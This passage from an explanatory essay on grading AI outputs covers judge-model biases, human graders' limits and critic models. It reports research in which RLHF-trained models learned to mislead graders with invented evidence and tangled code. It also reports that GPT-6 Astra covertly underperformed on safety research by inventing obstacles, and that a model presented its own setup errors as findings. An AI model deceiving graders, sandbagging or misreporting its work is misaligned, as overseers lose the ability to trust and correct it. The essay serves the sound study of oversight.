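| Quality of B, which is plain | 2 | 2 |
| Bonus for elaboration | 2 | 0 |
| Total for A against B | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
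| Chance that the judge prefers A | 73% | 73% |
| Better answer | B | A |

More answers would not help, because the same change works for all of them. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of comparisons by real judges. The data fitted every value of the bonus equally well, and sets with 26 times as many comparisons were no more informative. Developers can detect position bias, however, by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders, since any change in the verdict must come from the order.

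A statistical program will still produce an estimate of c, but only by making an assumption, usually that elaborate answers are no better or worse on average than plain ones. It therefore treats any advantage elaborate answers have as bias. If they really are better, the correction treats real quality as bias too. On SummEval, a collection of summaries in which people tended to rate the longer ones higher, the method found 52% of the best summaries without correcting for length and 43% with the correction.

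A developer can test the assumption on a few comparisons whose right answer they trust, and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with these labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten labels, this test never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. With five labels, the test approved a harmful correction twice.

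With ten labels, the test was much better at preventing harm from the correction than at securing its benefit. When the correction would have helped, the test approved it only 34% of the time with ten labels and 59% with forty. Xu and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge could also supply the trusted labels, at about 14 cents for forty. That is far cheaper than using people, but it requires evidence that the stronger judge can be trusted.

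The other remedy is to present the same content once plainly and once elaborately. The two versions have the same quality, so θ cancels and any preference between them must come from elaboration or position. If a judge with no position bias prefers the elaborate version 88% of the time, c is about 2. The comparisons need no human labels, but someone must check that the elaborate version adds nothing of value. This is easy when the additions are empty phrases and harder when they include, say, an extra explanation in a medical answer.

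### Which judges needed correcting

Xu and colleagues also tested 15 judges on answers made from true and false statements, so they knew the quality of each answer. Half of the answers, roughly, also contained confident-sounding phrases with no content. Each set had 30 answers, and the judge's comparisons were supposed to identify the five that contained only true statements. Some of the results were:

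| Judge | Sets of answers | Share of the best five found | Share found after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction helped five cheap judges considerably, while the leading models found all five of the best answers without it. Developers who can afford a leading model may therefore not need the correction, but the researchers tested each leading model on only one to three sets. The perfect scores may also mean that the task was too easy to expose a small bias.

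How biased GPT-4o-mini appears also depends heavily on how researchers measure the bias. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.010 between length and its verdicts. But when Xu and colleagues gave it pairs of answers with equal content, it chose the more elaborate one every time. It penalised obvious padding, so it seems to have favoured answers that looked more substantial, a bias that a measure based on length can miss.

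### When a judge can save more

The factor-of-two limit applies only when the judge is no better than the model it grades. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit loosens as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the labels needed from 1,000 to 250, and one that makes a tenth as many could reduce them to 50. These are the largest possible savings, and actual savings may be much smaller.

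Many developers can use a judge that is more accurate than the model it grades. A company that uses a small, cheap model to answer customers' questions, for example, can have a leading model grade the answers. A judge may also be more accurate than a stronger generator if the task is easier to check than to do, if the judge can see a source document or answer key, or if there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. The limit matters most to developers of the newest models, who may have no better model to use as a judge.

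Even an inaccurate judge can be useful if its errors are random. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that had the right answer to only 60% of MMLU questions and picked a wrong one at random for the rest. It ranked the models almost perfectly, because its errors lowered every model's score in much the same way. Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate, but its errors were not random, and it ranked the ten best models badly out of order. Developers could rank models without any human labels if they knew the judge's errors were random, but they would need some labels to find that out.

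## Can people still judge the work?

Having people make the final check ends the regress only if they judge well, and how well they judge depends partly on how researchers set up the check. Salimans and colleagues noticed this when online workers sorted real images from generated ones. Workers who got feedback on their mistakes learned to spot flaws, which made the same generator look worse.

With generated handwritten digits, the workers were right only 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. That result could mean the digits were excellent or the workers were careless. The researchers had reason to believe the digits were excellent, because colleagues who looked for flaws couldn't find any either.

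### People can agree and still be wrong

Trained people often agree with each other only moderately on hard material, as with the analyses of security flaws. Even high agreement wouldn't show that they were right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had students with Python experience judge whether programs solved difficult coding problems. The students' verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with the correct grades (0.49). They probably agreed partly because they checked programs in the same way. In a pilot study, participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs.

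The researchers then made an artificial grader that approved any program passing the two simplest tests for its problem. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, almost as high as the correlation between people. By the usual standard of the first view, it would look like a good replacement for a human grader, but it missed the same kinds of errors that people miss.

### Learning to convince people

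Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a generator on a reward that approximates human grades. Wen and colleagues trained two small models this way and compared how people graded their outputs before and after.

One model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests. The other read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained the second model separately with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. Graders had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program, and they could run the programs and write their own tests.

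Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved their outputs more often:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Graders' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
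| Programming, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first case, graders ended up doing worse than if they had flipped a coin.

The approval rate can rise even when the generator is no more accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 answers are correct and graders approve 48 of those. If they also approve 41% of the wrong answers, they approve about 64 answers, of which about 75% are correct. If training raises the share of wrong answers they approve to 65% and changes nothing else, they approve about 74 answers, of which only about 65% are correct. The generator seems to have improved by ten points, but its approved answers are less reliable.

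The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote more tangled programs, so graders had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. Wrong programs could pass all of a grader's three to five tests, even though the model had never trained on them.

The graders weren't making less effort, as they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540. When the researchers trained models on the correct grades instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests the problem came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

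The models are long out of date, and the time limits probably made the graders less accurate. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had produced the correct answers to the reading questions, so people could answer them if they had long enough. But giving people more time to label the training data may not be enough. The reward model in the first row learned from judgements that people made without a time limit, and the generator trained on it still became more misleading.

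These results mean that overoptimisation is harder to detect. When a generator exploits a judge's weakness, developers can usually notice by reading some of the outputs. Wen and colleagues point out that this check may fail when the judge learned its weaknesses from people, because the developers may share them.

### Grading AI like an employee

People can still notice problems that automatic scores miss. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The outputs were judged against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have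 rejected or revised all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up might have believed it, but a reader who knows how such experiments work can find the mistake in the settings.

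A second round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but Fable scored 17 points higher when people graded the work.

This doesn't prove that the hand grades are more accurate than the index. The two measure different things, and the gap might be smaller or larger on other tasks. But Epoch's staff are well placed to judge whether work is good enough for Epoch, since they would have to use it or fix it. They also used their grades to decide where AI could take over. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

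People also caught problems that automated checks had mostly missed. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

### When the experts' answers are wrong

Experts are less reliable when they have to supply the right answer to a difficult calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, with solutions from the specialists who contributed them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers asked for numerical answers, which are easy to compare, because they thought a language-model judge would introduce its own errors.

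*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes Suvrat Raju, one of the researchers, who put GPT-6 Astra's first score in the "late eighties". When the team investigated the apparent mistakes, Astra kept defending its answers. The specialists rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors in several of them. After they corrected these, Astra scored 49 out of 50. If its first score was 44 out of 50 (88%), the experts had been wrong on five problems that Astra had solved.

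The experts still decided which answer was right, by finding the errors in their own work. They had missed these errors when they first solved the problems, but could confirm them once they had a reason to look again. Tabarrok therefore goes too far when he concludes that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts.

The researchers could also easily have missed any mistake that Astra and the experts both made, because they looked for errors where the two disagreed. A shared mistake is unlikely to happen by chance when the answers are this hard to guess, but it could happen if both relied on the same faulty paper. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems.

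Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found similar errors on a larger scale. Physicists examined questions from six physics benchmarks and traced 308 apparent mistakes by models to their causes:

| Cause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The question was flawed or the official answer was wrong | 194 | 63% |
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 31% |
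| The model was wrong | 19 | 6% |

Most of the grader's errors came from programs that didn't recognise a correct answer in a different form. Most of the flaws in the questions were human errors. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

These figures don't measure how common bad questions are. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had got wrong every time. They therefore couldn't find questions on which the model's wrong answer matched an error in the answer key, and correcting the errors they did find was likely to raise the scores. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%, but the second score covers only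 the 116 of 202 questions that the researchers kept.

The evidence from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, is stronger. Ansari and colleagues didn't have its official solutions, so the physicists worked out their own. Before they changed the wording of any question, GPT-5.6 Sol matched their answers 83% of the time on the 56 problems they covered, compared with its published score of 32% on 70 problems. The 14 extra problems can't explain a gap this large.

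The physicists also recognised subtle mistakes by the model. In a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, GPT-5.6 Sol used the fragments' landing points to locate their shared centre of mass. This method is valid only if the fragments land at the same moment, which the question didn't say. The model made this mistake in all four attempts, so asking it again would not have revealed the problem, but a person who knew when the method applies could see it.

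### Giving graders a critic

If people can confirm an error more easily than they can find it, a model could find possible errors for them to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic model to describe bugs in code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

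Developers can make a critic more cautious or more eager. An invented example with 100 programs, 20 of which have one bug each, shows what they gain and lose. Each report concerns a different program, and a person needs five minutes to check it:

| | Cautious critic | Eager critic |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs reported | 10 | 18 |
| Real bugs missed | 10 | 2 |
| False bugs reported | 2 | 40 |
| Time to check every report | 1 hour | 4 hours 50 minutes |
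| Good programs rejected if the person believes half of the false reports | 1 | 20 |

The eager critic is better if the reviewer has five hours and can recognise a false report. Five hours is still much less than the almost 17 hours it would take to spend ten minutes on each program. But a reviewer who believes half of the false reports will reject 20 good programs in order to catch eight more bugs. The right setting therefore depends on how well the reviewer recognises false reports and how much harm a missed bug would do.

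Wen and colleagues write that, besides acting as critics, models can help people grade by splitting a task into smaller parts, writing test cases, or debating each other. They note that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. This gap is serious because a method that helps people find ordinary mistakes may not help with the errors that remain after a generator has learned to convince people. The debate experiment in which some people started with mistaken beliefs came closer to testing this.

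Test cases might have been especially useful to Wen's graders. The full test set averaged 34 tests per problem, and the misleading programs failed some of them even when they passed all the grader's own. A model that suggested unusual inputs could have exposed some of these failures. The grader would only have had to confirm that each input was allowed and work out what the program should do with it.

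### Who checks the critic?

A person has to trust the critic only when they can't check its report themselves. If the critic gives an input that it says will crash a program, the person can run the program on that input and see whether it crashes. The physicists didn't have to trust Astra either, because they could redo their own calculations. In these cases, the model makes the human's check easier without becoming another verifier that people have to trust.

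But if the critic reports no flaws, the person has no specific claim to check and, as in debate, must rely on the critic's record of finding them. The problem of verifying the verifier therefore remains for unreported errors.

A critic can also misdirect people's attention. If it lists five trivial faults, a reviewer with ten minutes may spend all that time on them and miss the serious one. A critic trained on people's ratings of its comments is also under the same pressure as Wen's generators. It may learn to report faults that sound convincing, especially when people can't easily check whether the faults are real. Developers can avoid this problem by rewarding the critic for finding bugs they planted themselves, because they know where those bugs are. But the critic may then become good at finding planted bugs and remain poor at finding natural ones.

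### Work that nobody can follow

Some outputs may be too long or difficult for anyone to follow, even with help, but people can still establish some things about them.

People can reject an output if they find one serious fault, even if they understand little of the rest. They can also choose problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) consists of 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because the decisive claims in a proposed solution are comparatively easy to check. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, with an average of 14.0% of problems judged solved. The problems had no answer key, so errors in one couldn't have lowered the score. But a benchmark built this way can't show how well a model does on problems whose solutions are hard to check.

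People can judge whether an output answers the right question and whether the answer matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that, for ten results OpenAI announced with Lean proofs, mathematicians still had to read the formal statements and decide whether the results were important. Chandra and colleagues think physicists are still needed to choose problems, because AI agents asked to suggest new ones tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting.

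Approval means much less when people can't follow the work. If a panel of engineers reads a long design and finds no fault, the design may be sound, or its faults may be too subtle for them to notice. Qualifications don't guarantee that they would notice, since the physicists who made errors in their own solutions were specialists. A better test is to plant known faults in similar designs and count how many the panel finds, much as Dietz and colleagues suggested planting wrong verdicts to test people who review a judge. If the engineers find 19 of 20 planted faults, their approval is good evidence against faults of that kind. If they find only 6, they would still approve a design with one such fault about 70% of the time.
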